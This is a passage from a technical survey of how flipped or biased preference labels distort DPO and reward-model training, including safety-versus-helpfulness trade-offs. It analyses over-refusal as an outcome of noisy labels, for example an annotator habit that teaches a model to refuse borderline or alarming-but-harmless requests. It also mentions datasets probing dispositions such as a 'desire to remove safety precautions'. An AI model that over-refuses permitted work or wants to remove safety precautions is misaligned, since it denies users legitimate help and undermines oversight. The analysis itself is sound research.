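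Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) restated the gradient version of this identity in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, while designing defenses against deliberate flips. They worked with log-linear models, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, and this shift stays the same throughout training. The gradient from correct labels has weight 1 − σ(z), so it shrinks as the model grows confident, but the opposing shift from flipped labels does not. On pairs where everyone agrees, the two cancel when 1 − σ(z) equals ε, at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2, that margin is log 4, or about 1.39.

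### Different flip rates for safety and helpfulness

Suppose a developer trains one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness and adds their scores. If 25% of the safety labels and 10% of the helpfulness labels are flipped, safety margins are multiplied by 0.5 and helpfulness margins by 0.8. The combined reward is then 0.5 × safety + 0.8 × helpfulness, which equals 0.8 × (0.625 × safety + helpfulness). The noise has cut the weight on safety relative to helpfulness by more than a third and raised the effective β by a quarter.

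Label noise can change which answer the model favors when it shrinks some score differences more than others. Say a user asks about doubling up on a common painkiller, and a cautious answer leads by 0.6 on safety but trails by 0.5 on helpfulness. With clean labels, the cautious answer leads by 0.1 overall. With noisy labels, its safety lead shrinks to about 0.3 and its helpfulness deficit to about 0.4, so it trails by 0.1. The developer can reverse the change by multiplying the safety score by 1.6 and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08. Varying these two settings traces the frontier, so correcting the labels would only move the model to a point on the frontier that the developer could already reach.

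The direction of that movement depends on which labels the developer cleans. In this example, correcting only the helpfulness labels would fully restore the helpfulness margins and leave the safety margins at half their size. The weight on safety relative to helpfulness would fall from 0.625 to 0.5, and the model could become less safe even if every correction was accurate.

Compensation is harder in DPO, which has no separate safety score to multiply. If the safety pairs and the helpfulness pairs use different prompts, a sufficiently flexible model fits the recorded probability on each pair regardless of how the loss is weighted. The developer would instead need a separate β for each group, 0.05 on safety pairs and 0.08 on helpfulness pairs. In a real language model the pairs share parameters, so weighting the loss has an effect, but no simple formula gives its size.

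### Large margins shrink more

The factor 1 − 2ε is accurate only for small margins. The exact fitted margin is the log-odds of the recorded probability, log(q/(1 − q)), and at ε = 0.2 it works out as follows:

| True margin | True preference | Recorded preference | Fitted margin | Share of margin kept | Clean-label β equivalent to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 59% | 0.17 |
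| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 49% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 | 41% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 | 27% | 0.37 |

A uniformly higher β would shrink every preference margin by the same proportion, but label noise shrinks the margins of the clearest preferences most, because no fitted margin can exceed log 4. As a result, an answer that nearly everyone recognizes as dangerous trails the preferred answer by only slightly more than an answer that most people find dubious.

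This matters for safety because the clearest comparisons in a dataset may well be between a refusal and dangerous instructions. If safety margins on these comparisons are around 3 and typical helpfulness margins are around 0.5, the same 20% flip rate shrinks the safety margins to 41% of their original size and the helpfulness margins to 59%. The developer could multiply the safety score by about 1.46 to restore the balance on dangerous requests. But the multiplier also applies to borderline requests, where a safety margin of 0.5 would count as 0.73. The model would be as firm as a clean-label model on dangerous requests and more inclined to refuse borderline ones. In this case even random noise makes the frontier worse, and adjusting β or the safety weight can't fully repair it.

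Label flips also make the fitted margins inconsistent with one another. Suppose A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. If 20% of labels are flipped, the best fit to A against B alone is a margin of 0.99, and the same is true for B against C. Together these imply that A leads C by 1.97, but the best fit to the direct comparison is 1.32. No three scores can match all three margins, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the dataset contains. If it contains only A against B and B against C, each of those margins is 0.99. If all three comparisons are equally common, each is about 0.79. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe this change in the log-odds as a bias and remove it with a loss designed for a known flip rate.

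### When the order of answers survives

Distorted margins might matter less if the reward model still ranked the answers correctly. Nishimori and colleagues call a learned reward rank-preserving if it puts one answer above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that such a reward is enough to improve on the reference model at every β. The only conditions are that the reference model gives every answer some probability and that at least two answers differ in true reward.

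The proof uses the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability, exp(r/β)/Z, which rises with the learned reward r. If the learned and true rewards rank answers in the same order, this factor also rises with the true reward. The gain in expected true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and this factor under the reference model, which is positive because the two rise together.

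A second theorem gives the conditions under which training produces a rank-preserving reward. People must prefer the truly better answer more than half the time, and every pair of answers must have some chance of appearing in the data. Minimizing the loss on a single pair must also favor the answer the majority prefers, which is true of the logistic loss. Random noise with ε below one half never turns a majority into a minority, so the theorem seems to guarantee that DPO keeps the right order on noisy data.

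However, the proof needs one set of scores that is optimal for every pair. Under random noise the logistic loss generally has no such set, because the best margin between two answers differs from the sum of the best margins along a chain of comparisons linking them. In an invented example, four answers have true rewards of 4.2, 4, 2 and 0. The dataset mostly compares the best answer with the worst, the second-best with the third, and the third with the worst. At ε = 0.2, the direct comparison puts the best answer 1.33 above the worst, but the chain of two comparisons puts the second-best answer 1.97 above the worst. The learned reward therefore ranks the second-best answer first. Correct labels would fix this, but unlimited data of the same kind would not, and neither would any value of β.

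Nishimori and colleagues recommend replacing the logistic loss with a symmetric one, where ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. The expected noisy loss is then (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK, so random flips rescale the loss without moving its minimum. Some symmetric losses are minimized by any sufficiently large margin, so scores spaced far enough apart can minimize the loss on every pair at once. With a symmetric loss, however, the size of the learned margins no longer measures how strongly people prefer an answer.

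### A rater who favors a recognizable style

Annotators may also err more often in one direction than in the other. Nishimori and colleagues considered labels that flip with one probability when the first-listed answer is better and with another when the second is. Their lemma reduces this asymmetric noise to random noise. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label doesn't change the loss on a pair, because the margin and the label both change sign. One can therefore swap a random half of the pairs without changing the loss, which averages the two flip rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. In their illustration, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and those labels are all correct, while half of the remaining labels are wrong. This is equivalent to random noise at a rate of 10%. Liang and colleagues had asserted the same equivalence in a single sentence.

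The reduction works for an annotator who tends to click the left-hand answer, provided the software assigns positions at random. Position is then independent of content, so every pair has the same average chance of having its label flipped.

The proof does not work for the example that Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate it, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator then mislabels every pair where the older model did better, for an overall flip rate of 20%. Random noise at the same rate would leave 80% of the labels on those pairs correct. Swapping the answers' positions doesn't help, because the annotator prefers GPT-4's answer wherever it appears. The proof matches the average flip rate across the dataset, which is not enough when the rate depends on the answers. Nishimori and colleagues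 acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this kind of noise.

A milder bias has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula for two flip rates that can describe it. Let η be the share of people who prefer the answer in the recognizable style. If the annotator wrongly rejects that answer with probability ε₀ and wrongly chooses it with probability ε₁, the recorded probability is

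q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

With ε₀ at 5% and ε₁ at 35%, this becomes 0.35 + 0.6η. The slope is the same as for random noise at 20%, but the line is 15 percentage points higher. Labels for an evenly matched pair now split 65–35 in favor of the recognizable style, and the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.62 for it. A plain answer that 70% of people prefer loses narrowly, and it wins only when more than 75% prefer it.

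Changing β cannot remove the bonus, because a lower β amplifies it along with every other difference in reward, and a higher β shrinks them all. If the annotator habitually favors an apology followed by a warning, the model learns to over-refuse. The developer could subtract the bonus from the reward, but would first need to know about the habit, for instance from a second group of annotators. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* also concludes that the model's margin alone may not be enough to judge how reliable a label is.

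### Unanimous preferences and single labels

In the argument so far, q is a stable average over many labels. But many preference datasets have just one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed why unanimous labels are a problem for DPO. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite margin, so the optimal DPO model gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

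Unanimity can easily arise by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and five will do so 33% of the time. The true margin is about 1.4, but the margin estimated from unanimous labels is infinite. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. A higher β lets the model reach a given loss with less movement away from the reference model, but it does not limit the margin. In practice, the margin stops growing because training ends or because updates from other pairs, which share the same parameters, counteract it.

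Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model provides some protection. Reward models tend to underfit unanimous labels and give finite scores, which keeps the KL penalty effective during language model training. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. Their alternative, IPO, maximizes the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the optimum stays finite. For a prompt with two answers drawn equally often and a penalty weight of 0.1, a unanimous preference multiplies the preferred answer's odds by e⁵, or about 150.

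The claim that noise acts like regularization is also weaker when each pair has only one label. Flipped labels then soften a learned preference only if the model generalizes across similar pairs, so that a few wrong labels partly offset many right ones. A model that memorizes every pair fits the wrong labels as confidently as the right ones.

An experiment by Nishimori and colleagues is consistent with this. They made 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the higher digit was the better item, and trained small reward models on them for 100 passes. With the logistic loss, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with no added flips to 80.8% with 10% and 58.3% with 40%. Random flips at those rates leave every majority preference intact, so the decline probably comes from fitting a limited set of labels too closely. Noise had a much smaller effect on their language models, which had 3 billion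 parameters and trained for one pass on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%, although the small-margin formula implies that this much noise is like raising β from 0.1 to 0.5. The drop in win rate and the implied rise in β aren't directly comparable. Every language-model run also used the same β, so the experiment can't show whether a lower β would have recovered the lost five points.

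### Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Developers sometimes penalize confidence deliberately. Label smoothing, a technique from image classification, trains a model toward a probability slightly below 100% for the recorded label. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the version for preference pairs, conservative DPO, which they credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Its loss is (1 − ε) times the DPO loss on the recorded label plus ε times the DPO loss on the reversed one, so the target probability for each chosen answer is 1 − ε.

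By the identity derived above, the conservative loss equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the margin, so smoothing clean labels has the same expected effect as randomly flipping a share ε of them. But smoothing treats every pair alike, while real flips reverse some labels and leave most unchanged, which gives the model errors to memorize. Smoothing also solves the problem of unanimity, since it caps each pair's optimal margin even when the pair has only one label. This cap can still be loose. At ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1, it allows the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, so the choice of β remains important.

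Smoothing does not correct labels that are already noisy. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the developer also smooths at 20%, small margins are multiplied by 0.6 twice, which leaves 36% of their true size, and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.28. Whether this helps depends on whether the model was overfitting. It did not help in experiments by Nishimori and colleagues. With 20% flips, conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, won 80.8% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 81.8% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, a set of pairs labelled by GPT-4, the figures were 56.8% and 58.3%. The paper's appendix prints the conservative loss with its two weights swapped. This is presumably a misprint, since the method nearly matched ordinary DPO when there were no flips.

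Other methods smooth each pair by a different amount. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and used the logistic function of the average as the new target. About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative average margin, so their targets fell below 50% and training pushed the model toward the answer labeled as rejected. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the recorded choice was "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice. The average margin was −5.86, which gives a target of 0.3% and effectively reverses the label. Changing β cannot do this, because it never changes which answer training favors.

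In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied the conservative loss to safety. They estimated the confidence in each label from the language model's internal activations, which differ between safe and unsafe answers. On three sets of harmful prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way gave toxic answers 21.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO. But the method also trained on new pairs built from the model's own answers. Ordinary DPO on pairs built with the same safety signal reached 22.8%, so smoothing accounts for at most about a third of the improvement. The comparison measured toxicity at only one setting per method, and a model that refused more often would also have scored better.

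### Deleting minority votes

Smoothing makes preferences look less certain than they are, while careless cleaning makes them look more certain. Suppose annotators split 75–25 over whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. The right margin is log 3, about 1.1. With 10% random flips, 100 labels would split 70–30 on average, giving a margin of 0.85. On average, only 7.5 of the 30 minority labels would be errors, and the other 22.5 would be real preferences. Another 2.5 errors would be among the 70 majority labels.

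Perfect cleaning would reverse those ten labels and restore the 75–25 split. A method that removes every label that disagrees with its judge will probably delete all 30 minority labels, including three correct labels for each error. The remaining data then show a unanimous preference, and β cannot limit its effect. Deleting even half the minority labels leaves a 70–15 split and a margin of 1.54, well above the true 1.1.

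Better detection cannot catch every flipped label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) proved in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that recovering every flipped comparison from one label per pair requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Margins between ordinary answers don't grow with the dataset, so in a large enough dataset, some errors on closely matched answers will always be indistinguishable from honest minority votes.

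In the same paper, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on data with 10–30% flipped labels, and their weighting method achieved a higher win rate than ordinary DPO did on clean labels. Label correction alone cannot explain this, because a method that only undid the flips could at best match DPO on clean labels. Part of the advantage may come from the weights keeping the model from fitting some pairs too closely.

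### A case where mild noise helped

If label noise acts like regularization, a small amount should help a model that is under-regularized. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found one such case in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller learns only from recordings of past behavior. They trained a scoring model on 1,000 pairs of short clips from simulated robots, with the safer clip in each pair labelled. The model then scored whole recordings, and the controller learned to imitate the highest-scoring ones. They ran a statistical test on 200 separately labelled recordings to check whether at most 25% of the selected recordings were unsafe.

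On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, flipping 5% of the preference labels raised the safe share of selected recordings from 83.4% to 85.5%, and the rate at which the selection passed the test rose from 46% to 77%. Haroon and Fleming attribute the gain to regularization of the most extreme scores, which the clean preference labels had left unreliable. The pass rate exaggerates the improvement because the test is very sensitive near its threshold, and the safe share rose by only two percentage points on a single task. Haroon and Fleming did not report a comparison with label smoothing or another explicit regularizer, which might have done as well without any wrong labels.

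Heavier noise, with 30% of labels flipped, reduced the share of safe recordings in the selection by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 on Swimmer, another simulated robot. Haroon and Fleming also tried a simulated labeller that mislabelled 5% to 15% of comparisons, mostly close ones. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for such errors, so with unlimited data they should not bias the scores. The navigation tasks were almost unaffected, but on Swimmer the share of safe recordings still fell by 33 points.

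## When label noise limits what a model can reach

Label errors that fall mainly on certain kinds of prompts can shrink margins and also make a harmless request look more dangerous than a harmful one. Neither changing β nor adding more data corrects that order. Errors that leave the order intact still make each label less informative, so the developer needs more labels to learn the same thing.

### The same errors in different places

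Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each labelled "refuse" or "comply". Of these, 150 are overtly harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and 150 are subtly harmful, describing something like stalking in neutral technical language. Another 200 sound alarming but are harmless, like the question about killing a frozen process, and the remaining 500 are plainly harmless. A perfect assistant would refuse the 300 harmful requests and answer the other 700. The annotators get 210 labels wrong, or 21%.

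Assume too that the model cannot tell apart prompts of the same kind, so all it learns about each kind is the share of "refuse" labels:

| Kind of prompt | Number | "Refuse" labels, errors spread evenly | "Refuse" labels, errors on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly harmful | 150 | 79% | 100% |
| Subtly harmful | 150 | 79% | 40% |
| Harmless but alarming | 200 | 21% | 60% |
| Plainly harmless | 500 | 21% | 0% |

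When label errors are evenly spread, every harmful prompt scores 79% and every harmless one 21%. Any cutoff between those scores separates the two groups perfectly, so the errors only reduce the margin between them.

In the last column, the annotators marked 120 of the 200 alarming but harmless prompts "refuse" and 90 subtly harmful ones "comply", and made no other mistakes. Alarming prompts now rank above subtly harmful ones. With a cutoff above 60%, the model refuses only the overt requests and misses half the harm. At 50%, it also refuses all 200 alarming prompts but catches no more harm. It refuses the subtly harmful prompts only when the cutoff is below 40%, where it still refuses 200 of the 700 harmless prompts. These errors have moved the frontier, because with correct labels the model could have caught all the harm without any over-refusal.

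Lowering β makes the model more decisive about both kinds of prompt, and a fixed bonus for refusing raises both scores equally, so neither changes which kind ranks higher. A separate helpfulness score is unlikely to help, because annotators who judge only helpfulness would want both kinds of request answered.

The reference model could help if it already refuses subtly harmful prompts more often than alarming ones. Training multiplies its odds of refusing by exp(margin/β), and the labels give a margin in favor of refusal of about 0.4 for alarming prompts and about −0.4 for subtly harmful ones. At a β of 1, the trained model still refuses subtly harmful prompts more often if the reference model's odds of refusing them are more than 2.25 times its odds of refusing alarming ones. At a β of 0.1, they would have to be about 3,300 times as high. Stronger regularization can therefore limit the damage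 from incorrect labels, but the model also learns less from the correct ones.

Testing the model on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. When errors are evenly spread, the correct policy agrees with 79% of new labels, the most any policy can reach. When errors fall on the difficult prompts, the correct policy still agrees with 79%, but a policy that refuses the alarming prompts and answers the subtly harmful ones agrees with 86%, despite being wrong on 350 of the 1,000 prompts. That higher agreement would make this dataset look cleaner than the one with harmless errors.

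Cleaning can help even when it is incomplete. If someone corrects 40 of the errors on alarming prompts and 30 of those on subtly harmful ones, two-thirds of the original errors remain. But the share of "refuse" labels becomes 40% for the alarming prompts and 60% for the subtly harmful ones, so a 50% cutoff again separates harmful from harmless perfectly. Correcting 70 of the evenly spread errors would widen the margins but not move the frontier.

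### Which errors leave a ranking intact

In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) studied labels that flip at one rate for positive examples and another for negative ones, regardless of the example's content. They proved that the probability of an example being labeled positive rises with the probability that it is truly positive, so both probabilities rank examples in the same order.

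They also derived a formula for the AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC on recorded labels = (1 − a − b) × AUC on true labels + (a + b)/2

In the example with evenly spread errors, the share a of recorded positives that are really negative is 38%, and the share b of recorded negatives that are really positive is 10%. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 on the true labels and about 0.76 on the recorded ones, which is the highest any ranking can reach on them.

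Such errors can be numerous and lopsided without harming the ranking. Suppose annotators miss the harm in 60% of harmful prompts and wrongly mark 10% of harmless ones "refuse". That makes 250 errors in the 1,000 prompts, more than before. Harmful prompts now have 40% "refuse" labels and harmless ones 10%, so a cutoff of 25% separates the two groups perfectly, although a cutoff of 50% refuses nothing. Computing the best cutoff in advance requires the two error rates, but a developer can also find it by testing a range of cutoffs against trusted labels. Changing the cutoff reverses the effect of the errors, which was to move the model along the frontier.

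*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the flip rate vary from one example to the next. If the rate stays below one half everywhere, the majority label remains correct. But this guarantee holds only at a 50% cutoff, and a developer who considers missed harm worse than an unnecessary refusal would choose a lower cutoff.

Suppose a developer wants to refuse any prompt with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. By the paper's formula, the matching cutoff on recorded labels is 14% for prompts with a 5% flip rate and 42% for prompts with a 40% flip rate, so no single cutoff works for both. A prompt with a 20% chance of being harmful and a 5% flip rate gets 23% "refuse" labels, while one with a 5% chance and a 40% flip rate gets 41%. Content-dependent noise can therefore worsen the frontier even when the majority label is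 right on every prompt.

Menon and colleagues proved that the ranking stays correct under one realistic kind of content-dependent noise, in which errors are most common where the right label is least certain and become rarer toward the clear cases. They tested this on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels mostly on the digits that were hardest to tell apart. With 30% of the labels flipped, a simple linear model still classified 94.5% of new digits correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while an algorithm designed for this kind of noise reached 81%.

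People make more mistakes on close calls, so the theorem covers much ordinary annotator error. It does not cover errors on the prompts that only sound alarming, because those aren't close calls. A careful reader has no doubt that stopping a frozen process is harmless, but the annotator reacts to an alarming word.

These results also assume a model flexible enough to fit the recorded probabilities. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, cited in the 2016 paper, showed that with linear models and a common family of loss functions, even random label flips can make a classifier about as inaccurate as guessing. Large language models are far more flexible, but giving each answer a single score can also be too restrictive, as in the four-answer example in the discussion of regularization.

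### What a random flip costs in data

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time, five points above an even split. In n comparisons, the share of votes for A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 400 comparisons for the five-point margin to be twice the standard deviation. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the margin by 0.6, reducing it to three points, and leaves the chance variation almost unchanged. Reaching the same ratio then takes about 1,110 comparisons, or 2.8 times as many. In general, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped.

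The exact calculation uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, in this case the margin. For a single comparison, it equals the squared slope of the recorded probability, as a function of the margin, divided by the variance of the label. With clean labels, the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) as well. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and change the variance to q(1 − q), where q is the recorded probability. The share of information that survives is

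(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

Near a tie, p and q are both close to one half, and only (1 − 2ε)² remains. For clear preferences the loss is greater:

| Flip rate | Information kept near a tie | Data needed near a tie | Data needed for a 95% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times | 29 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times | 127 times |

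The last column shows the labels needed to measure the size of a clear preference. A few labels, even noisy ones, are usually enough to show its direction. But its size matters when the developer weighs safety against helpfulness, so noise increases the number of labels needed even for the clearest safety judgments.

By the same arithmetic, 100 near-tie comparisons with 20% of their labels flipped are worth about 36 clean ones. Deleting exactly the 20 wrong labels would leave 80 clean comparisons, worth as much as 222 noisy ones. Reversing those labels instead would leave 100 clean comparisons, worth 278 noisy ones. A developer who can collect the extra noisy labels for less than the cost of cleaning has no reason to clean. Van Rooyen and Williamson argue that such choices about which data to acquire call for a general theory of how useful corrupted data are.

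### More data can also confirm a mistake

Additional labels bring the model's estimates closer to the recorded probabilities. If those probabilities rank the responses correctly, the estimates eventually will too, and the information lost to noise becomes unimportant. Otherwise, more labels make the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

In the 1,000-prompt example, alarming prompts get "refuse" labels 60% of the time and subtly harmful ones 40%. If the developer has only ten labels for each kind, the subtly harmful prompts will get more "refuse" labels than the alarming ones about 13% of the time by chance. With a hundred labels for each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

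With a large dataset, an image classifier can tolerate many random labels, but only up to a point. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added others with random labels. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognized 91% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

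The amount of data needed rose steeply with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels needed therefore rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The inverse-square rule predicts a factor of 21.5, since the correct label's advantage over chance fell from 1/11 to 1/51.

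Rolnick and colleagues also made certain wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most frequent wrong label was almost as common as the right one. The same limit applies in the refusal example, but it is harder to reach with ten classes. The right digit can be the most frequent label even when only 11% of labels are correct, whereas a preference pair has only two possible labels, so the right one must appear more than half the time. The added errors did not depend on anything about an image beyond its class, so the experiment did not test errors concentrated on misleading examples.

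### Noisy preferences in language models

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, carried this kind of analysis over to DPO and related methods. They assumed that a language model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is right and another for prompts where the second is. They then followed how the boundary between the clusters moves during a limited number of training steps. When the clusters are compact and far apart, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly until the flip rate gets close to one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as

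1 / [γ² (1 − 2ε)²]

apart from logarithmic factors, where γ measures how compact the clusters are. The flip rate enters exactly as in the calculation for near-ties. The other factor means that the same noise costs more when a model has trouble telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic datasets about particular dispositions in AI models, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. In Llama's representations, the two clusters were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and only 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate on the second disposition than on the first. The pattern was the same for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters better and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did worse on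 both. So the damage from a given error rate depends partly on the model, and a stronger model may need less label cleaning.

These experiments covered random flips and uncertainty about close calls, both of which leave the majority preference correct. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold also when each pair has its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing ε. That is reasonable if the rates are unrelated to content. But in the 1,000-prompt example, both arrangements of errors average 21%, and only one ruins the ranking. The accuracy measure also counts how often the model picks the right answer in a pair, which is weak evidence of the size of its margins or how often it would refuse.

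The rate of changed labels was much higher in the September 2026 scaling study by Aouad and colleagues. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, forming 300,000 pairs. In one version of the data, the higher-scoring answer was always labeled as preferred. In the other, the researchers drew the labels at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. They trained small reward models on growing portions of each version, used them to select answers, and recorded the highest gold reward achieved.

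With both the original and the changed labels, the gold reward followed Aouad and colleagues' growth law, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation with the original labels and 95.1% with the changed ones. Aouad and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, this kind of noise does not lower the achievable gain in the limit of very large datasets. They did so by comparing every answer with many others and ranking the answers by their share of wins, so that the random labels average out.

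The good fit supports only the shape of the curve. It would be just as good if the noise lowered reward by a constant amount, so it does not show that the noise left reward unchanged at any particular size. The changed labels are also minority votes of the kind predicted by the Bradley–Terry model, mostly between answers of similar quality, rather than errors in the usual sense. The study shows that a third of labels can favor the worse answer without changing the growth law when the noise is of this kind.

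The growth law also suggests that random flips reduce the final reward less than the table of data requirements might lead one to expect. With 300,000 comparisons and no tight limit on divergence, noise that multiplies the data requirement by 2.8 lowers the achievable gain by about 4%, and noise that multiplies it by 6.3 lowers the gain by about 8%. A developer would struggle to detect differences of that size. The proportional loss is larger when the dataset has only a few thousand safety pairs, so cleaning can help more there.

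### The case for ignoring label noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) argue in *Label Noise* that the best response to noisy labels is often to train on them as if they were clean. Their argument uses what they call relative signal strength. For two possible labels, this is how far a label's recorded probability is from one half, divided by how far its true probability is from one half. It is zero if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. Random flips at rate ε give every example a strength of 1 − 2ε, or 0.58 at a flip rate of 21%. When the errors fall on the difficult prompts, the strength is 1 for the overt and plain prompts and 0 for the alarming and subtly harmful ones.

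Let u be the share of examples whose strength is no greater than some level κ, and n the number of labels. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error rate below roughly

u/2 + c / (κ√n)

where c is a constant. The second term fades as data accumulate, and with κ equal to 1 − 2ε it leads back to the inverse-square cost of random flips. The first term does not depend on n at all. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an upper limit of the same form, with u in place of u/2 and a factor for the complexity of the model, so no method can guarantee much better.

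On the difficult prompts, where u is 35%, ordinary training with unlimited labels gets all 350 prompts with misleading labels wrong. Even a developer who knew which prompts these were could guarantee no better than guessing, which would get half of them right, because the developer cannot tell from the recorded labels which side is correct. A dataset in which annotators mistakenly mark 60% of alarming prompts "refuse" looks exactly like one in which 60% of careful annotators want a refusal.

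This is a strong objection to cleaning methods that use only the labels they are meant to clean. It doesn't apply to relabelling by better-informed people, or to a judge model that learned the difference between alarming and harmful requests elsewhere, because these add information that the theorem's assumptions exclude.

Zhu and colleagues also offer evidence that misleading labels are rarer than error rates suggest. In the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% are wrong. They trained one classifier on the correct labels and one on the noisy labels, compared the predicted probabilities, and estimated that at most 4% of images had no useful signal. They call this a conjecture, and simple classifiers could miss small groups of images with consistently wrong labels. With only two possible labels and an average error rate of 40%, the majority label would also be much less likely to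 be correct for every input.

In the paper's main experiment, a simple linear classifier was trained with noisy labels on the output of a large image model, which had learned without labels and was kept frozen. On a harder version of the task with 100 classes, the classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best competing method designed for noisy labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, though, a competing method did slightly better, at 96.3% against 95.7%. The pretrained model probably explains much of the classifier's success, since the same paper shows that an ordinary network trained from start to finish on noisy labels overfits them. The nearest equivalent for preference data would be to freeze a strong language model and train only the final layer that produces the reward.

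The theory also weights every mistake equally. A developer who cares more about missed harm than about over-refusal needs a model that ranks examples well away from the 50% cutoff. Menon and colleagues showed that label errors can do damage there even when they don't outnumber the correct labels. A low value of u would therefore be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that cleaning is unnecessary.

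To measure u for a safety dataset, a developer would need several ordinary labels and one trusted judgment for each prompt in a sample, with the prompts grouped by kind of request. The developer could then see on which kinds of request the majority of ordinary labels is wrong. Audits of HH-RLHF mostly report totals, such as the 25% of pairs that Yeh and colleagues' committee disputed. With a total of that size, u could be nearly zero, or it could be 25% or more.

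## Correcting the loss for known error rates

A developer who knows how often annotators make mistakes can change the loss function instead of the labels. The aim is to train on noisy labels and get, on average, the model that correct labels would have produced. Researchers developed the main techniques for ordinary classifiers and later adapted them to preferences.

### The transition matrix

A transition matrix gives, for each true label, the probability that annotators record each possible label. Suppose they label prompts "refuse" or "comply", miss the harm in 30% of harmful prompts, and wrongly mark 10% of harmless ones "refuse":

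| True label | Recorded as "refuse" | Recorded as "comply" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Comply | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With random noise, both error probabilities equal ε, so a single number describes the whole matrix.

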